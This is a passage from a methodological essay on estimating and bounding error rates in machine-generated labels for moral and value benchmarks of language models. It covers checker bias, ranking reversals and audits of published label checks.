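| At least two approve | 78.4% | 0.7% | 6.9% |
| At least one approves | 34.3% | 0.01% | 2.8% |

Majority voting gives an estimated error rate of 6.9%, the closest to the true rate of 8%, while a single checker gives 10.2%. Requiring all three checkers to accept a label catches nearly every error, but most of the labels it rejects are correct. If each checker independently accepts 95% of correct labels, all three accept only 86% of them (0.95³ ≈ 0.857).

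That matters for ValuePrism, the dataset that Sorensen and colleagues built with GPT-4, in which all three reviewers approved 87% of the valences (the labels for whether a value supports or opposes an action). The sample was so large that sampling error is tiny, but the 87% fits very different error rates, depending on how often one reviewer passes a right label:

| Right labels that each reviewer passes | Estimated error rate of the valences |
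|---|---|
| 95% | 0% |
| 97% | 4.8% |
| 99% | 10.6% |
| 100% | 13.4% |

These estimates assume three independent reviewers who each catch 70% of wrong labels. The results depend mostly on how often reviewers reject correct labels, and little on the 70% figure, because all three would miss only 2.7% of the errors. Checking more of the dataset wouldn't narrow the range, but publishing how many labels drew one, two or three objections would help. If every label were correct and each reviewer accepted 95% of them, 13.5% would draw one objection and less than 1% would draw more. Wrong labels would usually draw two or three.

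Careful people often disagree even on questions without moral content. In *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark of how well models judge their own abilities, five raters reviewed 600 items without seeing the automatic labels, and all five agreed on 85.5% of them. Five people who each erred independently on 3.1% of the items would all agree about that often.

Checkers may also make the same mistakes. *JABER* (2026), a method for controlling label quality, treats agreement between people and models as possible evidence of a shared bias. If all three reviewers misread the instructions in the same way, they will agree on the wrong label, and multiplying their individual error rates will make the panel look far more reliable than it is.

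### Is disagreement an error?

The calculations so far assume that each label is either right or wrong and that a checker who judges otherwise has made a mistake. With moral labels, the checker may instead hold a different view. Suppose 60% of people would accept a label and 40% would reject it. Even if every checker is careful, a panel of three random people would accept the label 65% of the time by majority and 22% of the time unanimously, and at least one of them would accept it 94% of the time.

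Unanimity also becomes harder to reach as the panel grows. A label that 95% of people accept gets unanimous approval from 86% of panels of three but only 60% of panels of ten. The lenient rule becomes easier to satisfy, since for almost any label, a large enough panel will include someone who accepts it. Only the majority rule approaches a fixed standard as the panel grows, which is the view of most people in the population the panel came from.

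Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, give the strongest recent evidence that disagreement carries information. They selected 500 short moral problems and had three people judge each one. Any two people gave the same verdict 88% of the time, which implies that all three agreed on about 82% of the problems. If a model had matched the majority verdict every time, about 18% of its labels would still have contradicted at least one person's verdict.

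The annotators in the study also gave reasons for their judgments, and they agreed much less on these. For everyday wrongs, they could choose several of ten principles, such as harm, truthfulness and promise-keeping. The average overlap between two annotators' choices (the number of principles both chose divided by the number either chose) was 0.42. For judgments about whether an excuse was good enough, it was 0.27. In one item, somebody refuses to pay at a toll booth because the car is stolen. All three annotators rejected the excuse. Two called it irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model labeled it morally wrong.

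A value label such as "loyalty" is closer to one of these reasons than to a verdict, so the low overlap is a concern for value benchmarks. Machidon and colleagues treat such differences as meaningful and use the majority verdict as a point of comparison without calling it moral truth. Their five annotators shared a broadly Central European background, so a more varied group might well have disagreed more.

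Klie and colleagues, however, argue that people can often recognize a wrong label even when no single label is right. Two people who would choose different principles might both accept either one if shown it, so a low overlap in free choices doesn't imply that checkers will reject many labels. Disagreement also doesn't always follow demographic lines. In another study of ValuePrism, Sorensen and colleagues collected 31,000 judgments from 613 people of varied backgrounds, about 45 for each value, right or duty. They found no notable differences between demographic groups, although people within a group may still have disagreed.

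Some disagreement comes from carelessness, and treating all of it as moral insight would excuse bad labels. Researchers can partly separate careless errors from moral disagreement by asking dissenters to look again without telling them how the others voted. Dissenters who misread who was lying to whom will usually change their answer, but those with a different idea of loyalty will not.

The right standard for judging labels depends on what the benchmark reports. If it reports which value an action serves, the checkers' majority vote is a reasonable default. The paper can also report how many labels all three checkers rejected, since few people would defend those. If a label gives a moral verdict and the benchmark is meant to represent how people differ, the full split of votes is more informative than any single label. The Rogan–Gladen correction also needs a standard, and Lee and colleagues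 assume that humans agree or that a rule fixed in advance resolves their disagreements.

### Do people accept a label because they can see it?

Most spot checks show the checker the machine's label and ask whether it is correct. Recent experiments suggest that showing the label can make checkers much more likely to approve it, at least when the task leaves room for interpretation.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers (350 in the published abstract). In the main part, five people labeled each of 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccines, using a list of 20 themes such as "mistrust or skepticism". A control group worked unaided. Three other groups saw GPT-4's suggested themes, each in a different format: plain text, text marked as coming from an AI, or highlighted options.

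In the control group, which didn't see GPT-4's suggested themes, a majority of the five people chose 40% of them. In the groups that saw the suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%. If a theme without majority support counts as an error, the same machine labels had an error rate of about 60% in a blind check and 13% to 19% in a check with the labels visible. Measured against the blind check, people who saw the suggestions caught at most about a third of the errors. GPT-4's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the assisted labels served as the answer key. Seeing the suggestions also didn't save time.

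But the blind answers aren't necessarily correct. Picking from 20 themes is hard, and some suggestions may have reminded people of themes they had overlooked. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a dataset about speakers' attributes, a model correctly identified several examples that the human annotators had missed. The experiment by Schroeder and colleagues shows how strongly suggestions influence people's labels, but it can't show how much of that influence made the labels worse.

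Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues (2026) had the same annotators work first unaided and then by correcting a model's labels. In the second round, the annotators agreed with each other much more and used the labels in different proportions. High agreement among checkers who have all seen the same suggested label is therefore weak evidence of quality.

Moral judgments can shift in the same way. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) gave 165 people 18 dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several, like the trolley problem. On 12 of them, a scripted "AI" voice or a group of six actors gave answers that most people would reject. On an index where lower numbers mean more conformity, participants averaged 1.12 after hearing the actors, 1.23 after hearing the AI give its answer with a sentence or two of reasoning, and 1.56 after hearing only the AI's answer.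 The explanation seems to have made the AI nearly as influential as a unanimous human group. ValuePrism's reviewers saw GPT-4's explanations as well as its labels, which may have made them more lenient.

*More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) concluded that showing annotators a model's hints had a negligible influence. Its annotators labeled 500 new examples of possible hate speech without the hints. Their agreement with each other, measured by kappa, which adjusts for chance, was 0.57 without hints and 0.59 with them. However, the study didn't compare their labels with the model's, so it could have missed a shift toward the model's answers.

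The design of the form can also affect how many labels checkers reject. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, half the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one, and they rejected fewer figures than the other half, both right and wrong. People with a favorable view of AI missed more errors, while a bonus for the most accurate checkers made no clear difference. The study had no group that worked without the AI's answers, so it can't show how many errors people missed because they had seen those answers. Approving a label should take as much work as rejecting one, so that the form doesn't bias the result.

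### Checking without showing the answer

The simplest remedy is to have people judge first and see the machine's label afterward, as in *WhoSaidIt*. *MM-SCALE* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a moral benchmark, used this order when people rated how acceptable an action was from 1 to 5. If a model's rating differed by at least one point, the form prompted the person to reconfirm their own rating, which the model could not overwrite. Such a prompt could still nudge people toward the model's answer, so researchers who use one should also keep each person's first rating.

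Having checkers judge an item before they see the model's label works better for ratings and verdicts than for values. A checker who reads a dilemma about covering for your sister might write "family" where the model wrote "loyalty", and a second person would then have to decide whether the two match.

Alt and colleagues avoided this problem when they rechecked TACRED. Their linguists saw the original label in an alphabetical list with other plausible labels, without being told where any of them came from. For moral values, a researcher could list the machine's label with three or four others, some taken from similar dilemmas, and ask the checker to mark every value that fits. The machine's label counts as wrong if the checker leaves it unmarked. The added labels roughly show how readily the checker accepts labels, but some of them may fit, so a second person should review any that the checker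 marks.

A blind check takes longer per item, so a researcher with a fixed budget may have to check fewer labels. A compromise is to run the whole check with visible labels, then have different people repeat a random part of it blind. If checkers reject 4% of the labels in the visible check and 12% in the blind one, the gap suggests that seeing a label makes people more likely to accept it, which additional visible checks would not have revealed.

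## Which error rate must be ruled out for a benchmark's conclusions to stand?

Label errors cannot account for a model's entire measured lead over another if the share of wrong labels is less than half the lead. For a 4-point lead, a check has to rule out an error rate of 2% or more, which requires checking at least 149 items and finding no errors. This rule covers the worst case, in which every wrong label favors the same model. If label errors are unrelated to the models' own mistakes, a 5% error rate would only shrink a true 4-point lead to 3.6 points.

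When a benchmark's labels name values instead of right answers, wrong labels distort the ranking of values, so the error rate has to be low for each value separately.

### Errors unrelated to the models' mistakes

Take a benchmark with two possible labels, such as "acceptable" and "wrong". A model's true accuracy, A, is the share of items on which its answer agrees with the human standard. A model scores a point if its answer and the label are both right. It also scores a point if both are wrong, because with only two options they must then match. If label errors are independent of the model's errors, its measured accuracy is

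A(1 − p) + (1 − A)p = p + A(1 − 2p)

The gap between two models' measured accuracies is (A₁ − A₂)(1 − 2p), where A₁ and A₂ are their true accuracies and p is the fraction of wrong labels. With 5% wrong labels, models that are truly 95% and 91% accurate score 90.5% and 86.9%, so both scores are too low but the better model still leads.

*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) derives the same factor. Independent errors only shrink the gap, so more items can make up for them. At a 5% error rate, a benchmark needs about 1.23 (1/0.9²) times as many items to detect the same true gap. The paper also proves that with a large enough labeling budget, giving each item one label identifies the better of two models more often than taking majority votes on fewer items. The theorem can fail when label errors favor the worse model.

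### Errors that favor one model

Suppose again that 5% of the labels are wrong. One model is 95% accurate and errs independently of the labeler. Another is 93% accurate but repeats all the labeler's mistakes.

| | Independent model | Model that shares the labeler's mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 95% | 93% |
| Answer and label both right | 90.25% | 93% |
| Answer and label both wrong | 0.25% | 5% |
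| Measured accuracy | 90.5% | 98% |

The better model is truly 2 points ahead but appears to be 7.5 points behind.

Correcting one label changes each model's score by at most one item, so it changes the gap between two models by at most two items, when one model gains an item and the other loses one. If a share p of the labels is wrong, correcting them can therefore move the gap by up to 2p. In the example, the limit is 10 points and the gap moved by 9.5.

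| Measured lead | Error rate to rule out | Items to check, if none are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 10% | 29 |
| 10 points | 5% | 59 |
| 4 points | 2% | 149 |
| 2 points | 1% | 299 |
| 1 point | 0.5% | 598 |

If the sample contains errors, the smallest safe lead is twice the upper bound on the error rate. Finding 5 errors in 100 labels gives an upper bound of 10.2%, so only leads of more than about 20 points are safe. In an acceptance plan of the kind Klie and colleagues recommend, a sensible choice for the unacceptable error rate is half the smallest lead that matters.

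If a fraction p of the labels are wrong, a single model's score can be off by at most p. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) applies this bound to a test set that a language model wrote and labeled. A model from another family agreed with 96.5% of the 1,065 labels, and the paper concludes that any model scoring within 3.5 points of the maximum could be perfect.

The worst case is far more pessimistic than assuming that each wrong label is equally likely to favor either model, because most of the errors would then cancel out. *SALUS* (2026) makes that assumption in an audit of BIRD, a benchmark that tests whether systems can turn questions into database queries. Its upper limit for the standard deviation of the gap amounts to 2√(p/N). For 3,000 items (N) with 5% wrong labels (p), that is 0.8 points, compared with a worst case of 10. *SALUS* estimates that 37% of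 BIRD's development set is wrong. Even with random errors, it finds that gaps below 5.09 points are indistinguishable from noise and that the top system can't be separated from the next 20. In the worst case, errors at that rate could move a gap by 74 points.

### Do models share the labeler's mistakes?

Models often make the same mistakes, so an error rate that would be harmless if their errors were independent may still matter. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

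Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the answer key. This key overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that produced it, especially those from the same company. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because they lost points whenever they were right and the key was wrong.

In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much models benefit from writing their own tests. They divided each model's score by the average score of seven models, both on tests the model had generated and on a human-made benchmark. The ratio was higher on the model's own tests, by an average of 0.10 in mathematics and 0.06 in language understanding. In mathematics, wrong labels accounted for 67% of the combined effect of wrong labels, topic choice and writing style; in language understanding, they accounted for 80%. A paper that ranks models on machine-assigned right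 answers should therefore leave out the labeling model, or at least mark its score, and treat closely related models with caution.

A model can also share a benchmark's mistakes without having labeled it. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) tested 114 models on seven benchmarks and flagged 874 items on which stronger models were less likely to agree with the label. One reward model (a model that scores other models' answers) agreed with 78% of the flagged labels on preference tasks, while similar models agreed with 38%. It may have seen those labels in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to such benchmarks. Land and Bikel couldn't tell which, because the training data isn't public.

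### Check the items on which the models differ

A researcher who only wants to protect a comparison between two models from label errors needs to check far fewer labels. If both models give the same answer to an item, correcting its label changes their scores equally, so only items they answer differently affect the gap between the scores.

Suppose two models give different answers to 300 of 3,000 items with two possible labels. The leader matches the label on 210 of them and the other model on 90, so the lead is 4 points. Wrong labels among the 90 would make the true lead larger, so only the 210 need checking. The lead would disappear if 60 of those 210 labels were wrong, an error rate of 28.6%. A random sample of 9 of the 210 with no errors rules out an error rate that high, and so does a sample of 20 with at most 2 errors.

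The checkers shouldn't know which model gave which answer. A check like this applies to only one comparison and doesn't estimate the error rate of the whole dataset. The makers of a benchmark don't know which models people will later compare, so they still need a bound on that rate.

### What happens to rankings when people correct the labels?

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets, then had crowdworkers review them. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels in a test set were wrong. The workers confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 images from ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, but correcting the labels left the ranking of 34 models essentially unchanged.

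On the mislabeled images alone, NASNet, a large model, ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The larger models had apparently learned to reproduce the labelers' systematic mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues then raised the error rate by removing correctly labeled images. Once the share of mislabeled images had risen from 2.9% to 9%, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 by the corrected labels, though ResNet-50 still led by the original ones. A separate expert review suggested that nearly 20% of ImageNet's labels were wrong, so even the corrected ranking relied on many bad labels.

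Two recent audits also found small changes in rankings:

- *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) corrected labels in a sample from ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult images. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.90 between the original and corrected rankings. This means that about 5% of the pairs of models changed order.
- *KnowVis* (2026) had people correct an automatic judge's mistakes about five image generators. Tau was 0.80, which with five models means that one pair swapped places.

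Correcting a benchmark's labels can change the verdict on many answers while barely changing the score. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, corrections raised one model's score only from 64.3% to 65.3%, but they turned 26% of its original errors into successes and 13% of its successes into errors. Overall, they reversed the verdict on about 18% of its answers, and most of those changes canceled out.

Labeling errors don't always cancel out. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) audited a benchmark on the meanings of words in context. Reviewers changed 211 labels, and on those items GPT-5.5 gained 190 correct answers and lost 5, so its score under the old labels had been too low. However, the reviewers examined only items that a panel of models had flagged, and a random sample might have included more errors that favored the models.

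The largest changes in rankings come from BIRD. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, found errors in 263 of the 498 items (52.8%) in one part of it. They also corrected 48 of 100 random items from the development set and retested 16 systems. One system rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. Systems moved by five places on average and by up to nine. The correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.32.

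People wrote BIRD's questions and answers, so high error rates aren't limited to machine labels. Besides correcting labels, Jin and colleagues rewrote 19 questions and changed the database for 6 items. Systems with similar scores can also easily change places when there are only 100 items. But the study shows that a ranking can become unreliable when about half the items are faulty.

These audits don't establish an error rate that is safe for every benchmark. Rankings mostly held when errors were uncommon or affected models similarly, but the NASNet and ResNet-18 results show how much it can matter when some models match the labelers' mistakes more often than others. Without evidence about which models the errors favor, only the 2p limit is safe.

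### When the labels name values

In a benchmark with no right answers, wrong labels change how often a model appears to choose each value.

Suppose a benchmark measures how often a model chooses the option labeled "truthfulness". A share e of those labels is wrong. The model chooses the option in a share v of the dilemmas where the label is right and a share u of those where it is wrong. The measured rate is

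(1 − e)v + eu

If v is 75%, u is 45% and e is 10%, the measured rate for truthfulness is 72%. If the model's rate for care is 73% and all the care labels are right, care appears to rank above truthfulness, although truthfulness actually ranks higher.

The measured rate differs from v by e × (u − v), so it can be off by at most e, and the gap between two values can be off by at most the sum of their error rates. To show that label errors can't account for all of a 10-point gap, a checker has to show that this sum is below 10%, which takes 30 labels of each value with no errors. An error rate of 5% for both values is the hardest case to detect, and even then all 60 labels would be right only 4.6% of the time. Checking 30 labels for each of 16 values takes 480 checks. If none are wrong, label errors can't account for all of any 10-point gap in the ranking.

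A bound for the whole dataset gives much weaker protection. If a checker finds no errors in 200 of 3,000 items, up to 44 wrong labels are still possible. If "truthfulness" appears in only 220 dilemmas and all 44 errors involve it, its error rate is 20%. But a sample of "truthfulness" labels can't reveal dilemmas that should have had that label but got another one, so some random items from the whole dataset are worth checking too.

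The gaps between moral values' scores can be small. In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked ten models which of two people was morally better, each described by one act. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, as in chess, and averaged the ratings within each of five groups of moral concerns. Across the models, loyalty averaged 1,009 and fairness 1,005. The loyalty group has 36 acts. If one act was rated 200 points above the group's average but didn't belong in the group, removing it would lower the average by almost 6 points and put loyalty below fairness.

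Comparing two models on the same value is often safer than comparing two values. If the labeler tends to write "truthfulness" where "tact" would fit better, the mistake affects both models' rates for truthfulness, and much of the effect may cancel out when the researcher compares the models. It doesn't cancel out when the researcher compares truthfulness with loyalty.

### Rerunning the analysis with human labels

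A researcher can replace the machine labels with human ones and see whether the conclusion changes, instead of setting a maximum error rate. This is simplest when people have labeled every item. Zhang and colleagues had human labels for every item, and their main finding held in all ten models after they regrouped the data by those labels.

If people have checked only a sample of the labels, the researcher can use that sample to estimate how much label errors shift the result. Suppose one model leads another by 4 points on 3,000 items, each with two possible labels, and people find 8 wrong labels in a random sample of 200. Correcting a label that favored the leader reduces its lead in the sample by two items, and correcting one that favored the other model increases the lead by two. If both models gave the same answer, correcting the label doesn't change the lead.

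| Errors favoring the leader | Errors favoring the other model | Errors favoring neither | Estimated true lead | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 1.0 point | 2.6 points |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 4.0 points | 1.4 points |

With 8 errors in 200, the upper bound on the error rate is 7.1%, so the worst-case rule would reject a 4-point lead in both rows. The rerun shows that the lead is doubtful in the first row but probably real in the second.

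The standard errors here are rough because they are based on only a few errors. If the check finds no errors, the estimated shift and its standard error are both zero, and the method fails in the same way as the Wald interval. The researcher should then go back to the exact bound and the 2p limit.

The result of a rerun also depends on which labels people change. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited 8,552 pairs of chatbot answers in which people had marked the better answer. Of the labels on 450 pairs that an algorithm had flagged, one model marked 191 as wrong, at least two of three models marked 118 as wrong, and all three marked only 38 as wrong. People reviewing moral labels could differ just as much in strictness, so it makes sense to run the analysis once with every disputed label changed and once with only the clear errors changed.

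The paper should then report the result for each model. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) recalculated two public leaderboards without the tasks it had flagged as faulty, and warns that an average change can hide individual models moving in different directions.

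## What do published checks of moral and value labels rule out?

None of the published checks below shows, by its own standard, that fewer than 5% of a dataset's moral labels are wrong. In one benchmark, people checked all 229 items and disagreed with 31 labels of one kind and 22 of another. A check of 99 reasoning traces rules out error rates above about 20%. Several other checks report only a mean rating or a similarity score, neither of which gives an error rate.

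Three of the checks come from *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), which tested whether rewording a dilemma or changing the prompt alters a model's verdict. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (Nie, Mai and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to label Reddit posts with the value at stake. In the Moral Composition Arena benchmark, Zhang and colleagues asked models which of two people was morally better. The framework scores come from *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*.

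| Labels | Items checked | People per item | Saw the machine label? | Errors found | Exact two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Composition Arena, type of concern | 229 of 229 | 3 | No | 31 (13.5%) | Not needed |
| Moral Composition Arena, intensity | 229 of 229 | 3 | No | 22 (9.6%) | Not needed |
| Reasoning traces, early commitment | 99 of 9,819 | Not stated | Apparently not | 13 (13%) | 7.2% to 21.4% |
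| Reasoning traces, verification | 99 of 9,819 | Not stated | Apparently not | 11 (11%) | 5.7% to 19.0% |
| Reasoning traces, quality of verification | 74 of the 99 | Not stated | Apparently not | 15 or 16 (about 21%) | 11.8% to 32.7% |
| Verdicts in free-form answers | 59 of 4,800 | 2 | Apparently not | 31 by one person, 26 by the other | Not valid for the whole set |
| Values in Reddit posts | 290 of about 2,900 | 2 | Yes | Mean ratings only | None |
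| Values in AI-risk dilemmas | 150 of 3,000 | 2 | Yes | Mean rating only | None |
| Framework scores for reasoning steps | 50 of 14,384 | 1 or 3 | No | Similarity only | None |
| Values, rights and duties in ValuePrism | About 21,800 of 218,000 | 3 | Yes | 9%, counting any objection | 8.6% to 9.4% |
| Values in DailyDilemmas | None | None | – | – | None |

The intervals assume that each sample is a simple random one and that every human verdict is correct. ValuePrism's labels are grouped by situation, so its real interval is somewhat wider.

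### When people check every item

Moral Composition Arena describes 229 acts, such as enforcing a rule or pulling a stranger from a burning car. Each act has a label for its main moral concern (care, fairness, loyalty, authority or sanctity) and another for its intensity, from −2 for an extreme wrong to +2 for an extreme virtue. A language model assigned the intensity labels. The paper doesn't attribute the moral-concern labels to a model, so the 31 errors among them aren't evidence about machine labeling.

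Three annotators judged all 229 acts in the dataset without seeing either label. Zhang and colleagues compared the concern labels with the annotators' majority choice and the intensity labels with their median rating. They report 95% intervals for both results, but the counts of 31 and 22 need no interval for these acts, because the annotators checked every act and there is no sampling error.

An interval is meaningful if the researcher plans to label more acts with the same model and prompt. The 22 intensity errors would then give an interval of 6.1% to 14.2% for the error rate. But this assumes that the new acts resemble the old ones. Zhang and colleagues took 149 acts from published psychology studies and added 80 extreme ones to fill out the scale. Those 80 may be easier to label than ordinary behavior, in which case the error rate on everyday acts would be higher than the measured rate.

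Checking every act still leaves uncertainty from the choice of annotators. All three annotators agreed on the concern behind 202 acts, and the benchmark had a different label for 20 of them. They agreed on the intensity of 191 acts, and the benchmark differed on 4. Counting labels as wrong only in these cases lowers the number of errors from 31 to 20 for concerns and from 22 to 4 for intensity. Most of the intensity errors could therefore disappear with a different panel.

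### Rerunning the result with human labels

Zhang and colleagues used only 20 of the 229 acts in their main experiment, combining them into 160 profiles that each describe a person by two acts. The annotators disagreed with the model's intensity labels for two of the 20. Each act appears in 16 profiles, and one profile contains both of these acts, so the two errors affected 31 profiles, or 19%.

The published group sizes show what the errors were. With human labels, the number of profiles that pair an extreme virtue with a minor wrong falls from 20 to 13, and the number with two minor virtues rises from 10 to 19. This is possible only if people moved one act from extreme virtue to minor virtue and the other from minor wrong to minor virtue. The second change is two levels. Only one intensity label in the dataset was off by more than one level, so this was the largest error, and it happened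 to be on an act that the experiment used 16 times.

The main finding still held. Models preferred a person with an extreme virtue and a minor wrong to one with two minor virtues, even when the separate ratings of their acts added up to about the same.

| Labels used | Average advantage in Elo points | 95% interval | Models with a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.0 | 24.5 to 43.0 | 10 of 10 |
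| Human | 36.9 | 27.3 to 43.8 | 10 of 10 |
| Original, without the two disputed acts | 40.6 | 29.6 to 49.0 | 10 of 10 |

These intervals cover variation in the models' choices, not the effect of picking 20 other acts. But the rerun shows that the two intensity errors didn't produce the finding. A random check of 100 of the 229 acts would have included both disputed acts only 19% of the time. Checking the 20 acts in the experiment would have been enough to protect this result.

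### The 99 reasoning traces

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected the reasoning traces that three models wrote before giving their judgments on everyday conflicts, and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label 9,819 of them. One label recorded early commitment, or taking a side in the first third of the analysis. Another recorded verification, such as reconsidering a first impression or making the best case for the other side. If a trace contained verification, a third label marked it as strong or weak.

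People checked 99 traces, 33 from each of the three models. The models had contributed nearly equal numbers of traces, so the sample is close to proportional. People and Gemini agreed on 87% of the early commitment labels and 89% of the verification labels. If the percentages describe single verdicts, they must correspond to 86 and 88 traces. The one-sided upper bounds on the error rates are 20.1% for early commitment and 17.7% for verification.

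For the quality of verification, the paper reports 79% agreement on 74 traces. No whole number of traces gives that percentage, since 58 is 78% and 59 is 80%. The figure could be an average over two annotators, with 117 agreements in 148 judgments. If so, the other percentages may also be averages, and the error counts in the table are approximate.

The people also had less information than Gemini for early commitment, because they saw only the opening and the first third of the analysis, while Gemini's prompt contained the full trace and the final verdict. This difference, rather than a mistake by Gemini, may explain some of the 13 disagreements.

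The paper uses the labels to compare models. Gemini found early commitment in 68.4% of the traces from QwQ-32B and 51.2% of those from Claude, a gap of 17 points. Label errors could account for the whole gap if the two models' error rates add up to 17 points or more. The check covered 33 traces per model, too few to rule this out, since even 4 errors would put the upper bound on a model's error rate at about 26%. The errors would have to raise QwQ-32B's figure and lower Claude's, which seems unlikely, but separate agreement figures for each model would have been better evidence.

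It is also unclear which results the check covers. The main text reports verification in 45.8% of traces, while the appendix, which describes the 99-trace check, reports it in 85.6%. Even a 19% error rate couldn't explain this 40-point difference, so the two figures probably come from different prompts or definitions.

The main text reports 87% agreement on verification and 85% on its quality in a check of 100 traces. It also reports that the labeling prompt included examples from the human-labeled traces. If the researchers measured agreement on those same traces, the model had already seen some of the answers, and the figures would be too high.

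### Rewritten dilemmas and free-form verdicts

The same study used Gemini to rewrite 2,939 Reddit dilemmas in eleven ways, for example by adding a sentence about the weather or telling the story in the third person. Comparing the versions makes sense only if the moral conflict stays the same. Two reviewers read 100 rewrites, and both judged that every one preserved the conflict. If the 100 were a random sample, the upper bound on the share of rewrites that changed the conflict is 3.0%.

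The bound is weaker for a single kind of rewrite. Changes in point of view altered 24.3% of verdicts, compared with 7.5% for superficial edits. If the 100 rewrites were spread evenly over the eleven kinds, about 18 changed the point of view, and finding no failures among 18 gives an upper bound of 15.3% on their failure rate. That is slightly less than the 16.8-point gap between the two percentages, so failed rewrites could explain most of the gap but not all.

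The reviewers hardly agreed on another question, whether a rewrite had made unintended changes. One flagged 19 of the 100 rewrites and the other flagged 8. They gave the same answer for 75, so only one rewrite was flagged by both reviewers, and 26 were flagged by at least one.

| A rewrite fails if | Failures in 100 | Exact two-sided 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Both reviewers flagged it | 1 | 0.03% to 5.4% |
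| Either reviewer flagged it | 26 | 17.7% to 35.7% |

The intervals don't even overlap, so the choice of rule matters more here than sampling error.

The third check covers answers that models gave without being asked for a fixed verdict. GPT-4.1-mini sorted 4,800 such answers into five categories, such as "the narrator is at fault" or "no verdict". Two people classified a sample that deliberately included extra ambiguous answers. After the researchers removed duplicates, the sample contained 59 answers. One person agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on 28 of them and the other on 33. They agreed with each other on 40.

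About half of the machine labels in this sample would therefore be wrong by either person's standard. But the error rate across all 4,800 answers is probably lower, because the sample favored hard cases. Agreement was also much higher when the categories were reduced to whether the narrator was to blame.

The model labeled 40% of the sampled answers "no verdict", while people gave 15% to 19% that label. This matters for one of the study's main results, that the share of answers blaming only the narrator fell from 38.2% with a fixed set of verdicts to 9.2% in free-form answers. On the unedited dilemmas, the model labeled 21% of the free-form answers "no verdict". Even if all of those had really blamed only the narrator, the share would have risen only to about 30%. So overuse of "no verdict" can't explain the whole drop, though other labeling errors might add to it.

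### Mean ratings of value labels

Nie and colleagues give the example of a Reddit post whose narrator refuses to lend a large sum to a struggling friend. GPT-4o labeled the value at stake as security and the expected direction as less blame, meaning that a person who cares more about security should be less likely to blame the narrator. Two annotators saw both labels for 290 posts, about 10% of the posts for each value, and rated how reasonable each label was from 1 to 5. The mean rating was 4.10 for the value and 4.38 for the direction.

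The means only loosely limit the share of bad labels. A rating of 1 or 2 is at least three points below the maximum, and the average value rating is 0.90 points below it, so at most 0.90/3, or 30%, of the value ratings can be 1s or 2s. The limit for the direction ratings is 21%. Either share could also be zero.

The annotators' value ratings were within one point of each other for 93.1% of the 290 posts and differed by at least two points for the other 20. When two ratings on this scale differ by that much, the lower one is at most 3, so at least 20 value labels (6.9%) received a 3 or lower from at least one annotator. By the same reasoning, at least 28 direction labels (9.7%) did too. Under the study's instructions, a 3 for the value means that it could apply but that another may be more central.

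By the same calculation, up to a quarter of the ratings for the AI-risk dilemmas could be 1s or 2s, given their mean of 4.25. One line listing how many items received each rating would let readers choose their own cutoff.

Nie and colleagues also report results for each value, and some values have few posts. Achievement has 95, and the check included about 10 of them. Even if all 10 labels were right, as many as 23 of the 95 could be wrong.

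Wrong directions would probably weaken the study's main result rather than create it. The researchers trained models to rate one value as unimportant, then measured whether their verdicts on the posts moved in the expected direction. If 10% of the directions were reversed, and those posts were otherwise typical, the measured effect would be about 80% of the real one. Random label errors shrink a gap between two models in the same way.

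Conformity is the only value for which the verdicts moved the wrong way in all three models, by 2.4 to 3.6 points. Mostly reversed labels would produce this, but the shift became positive in all three models when the researchers kept the same labels on the posts and reworded the training statements about conformity to describe actions instead of restraint. This is fairly good evidence that most of the conformity labels had the right direction.

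### A similarity score

*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* uses 25,352 machine annotations. In 14,384 of them, a model divided 100 points among five ethical theories according to how much a step in another model's reasoning relied on each. Three people did the same for 30 steps each, including 20 that all three scored, so the check covers 50 different steps.

The paper reports an average cosine similarity of 0.859 between the human and machine scores, where 1 means identical proportions. An average this high doesn't require close agreement, because cosine similarity is nearly always high when the points are spread over several theories. One published example gives the theories 35, 20, 25, 10 and 10 points. A person who ignored the text and gave each theory 20 points would have a similarity of 0.90 with that example. Swapping the first two scores, so that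 a different theory leads, would give 0.91.

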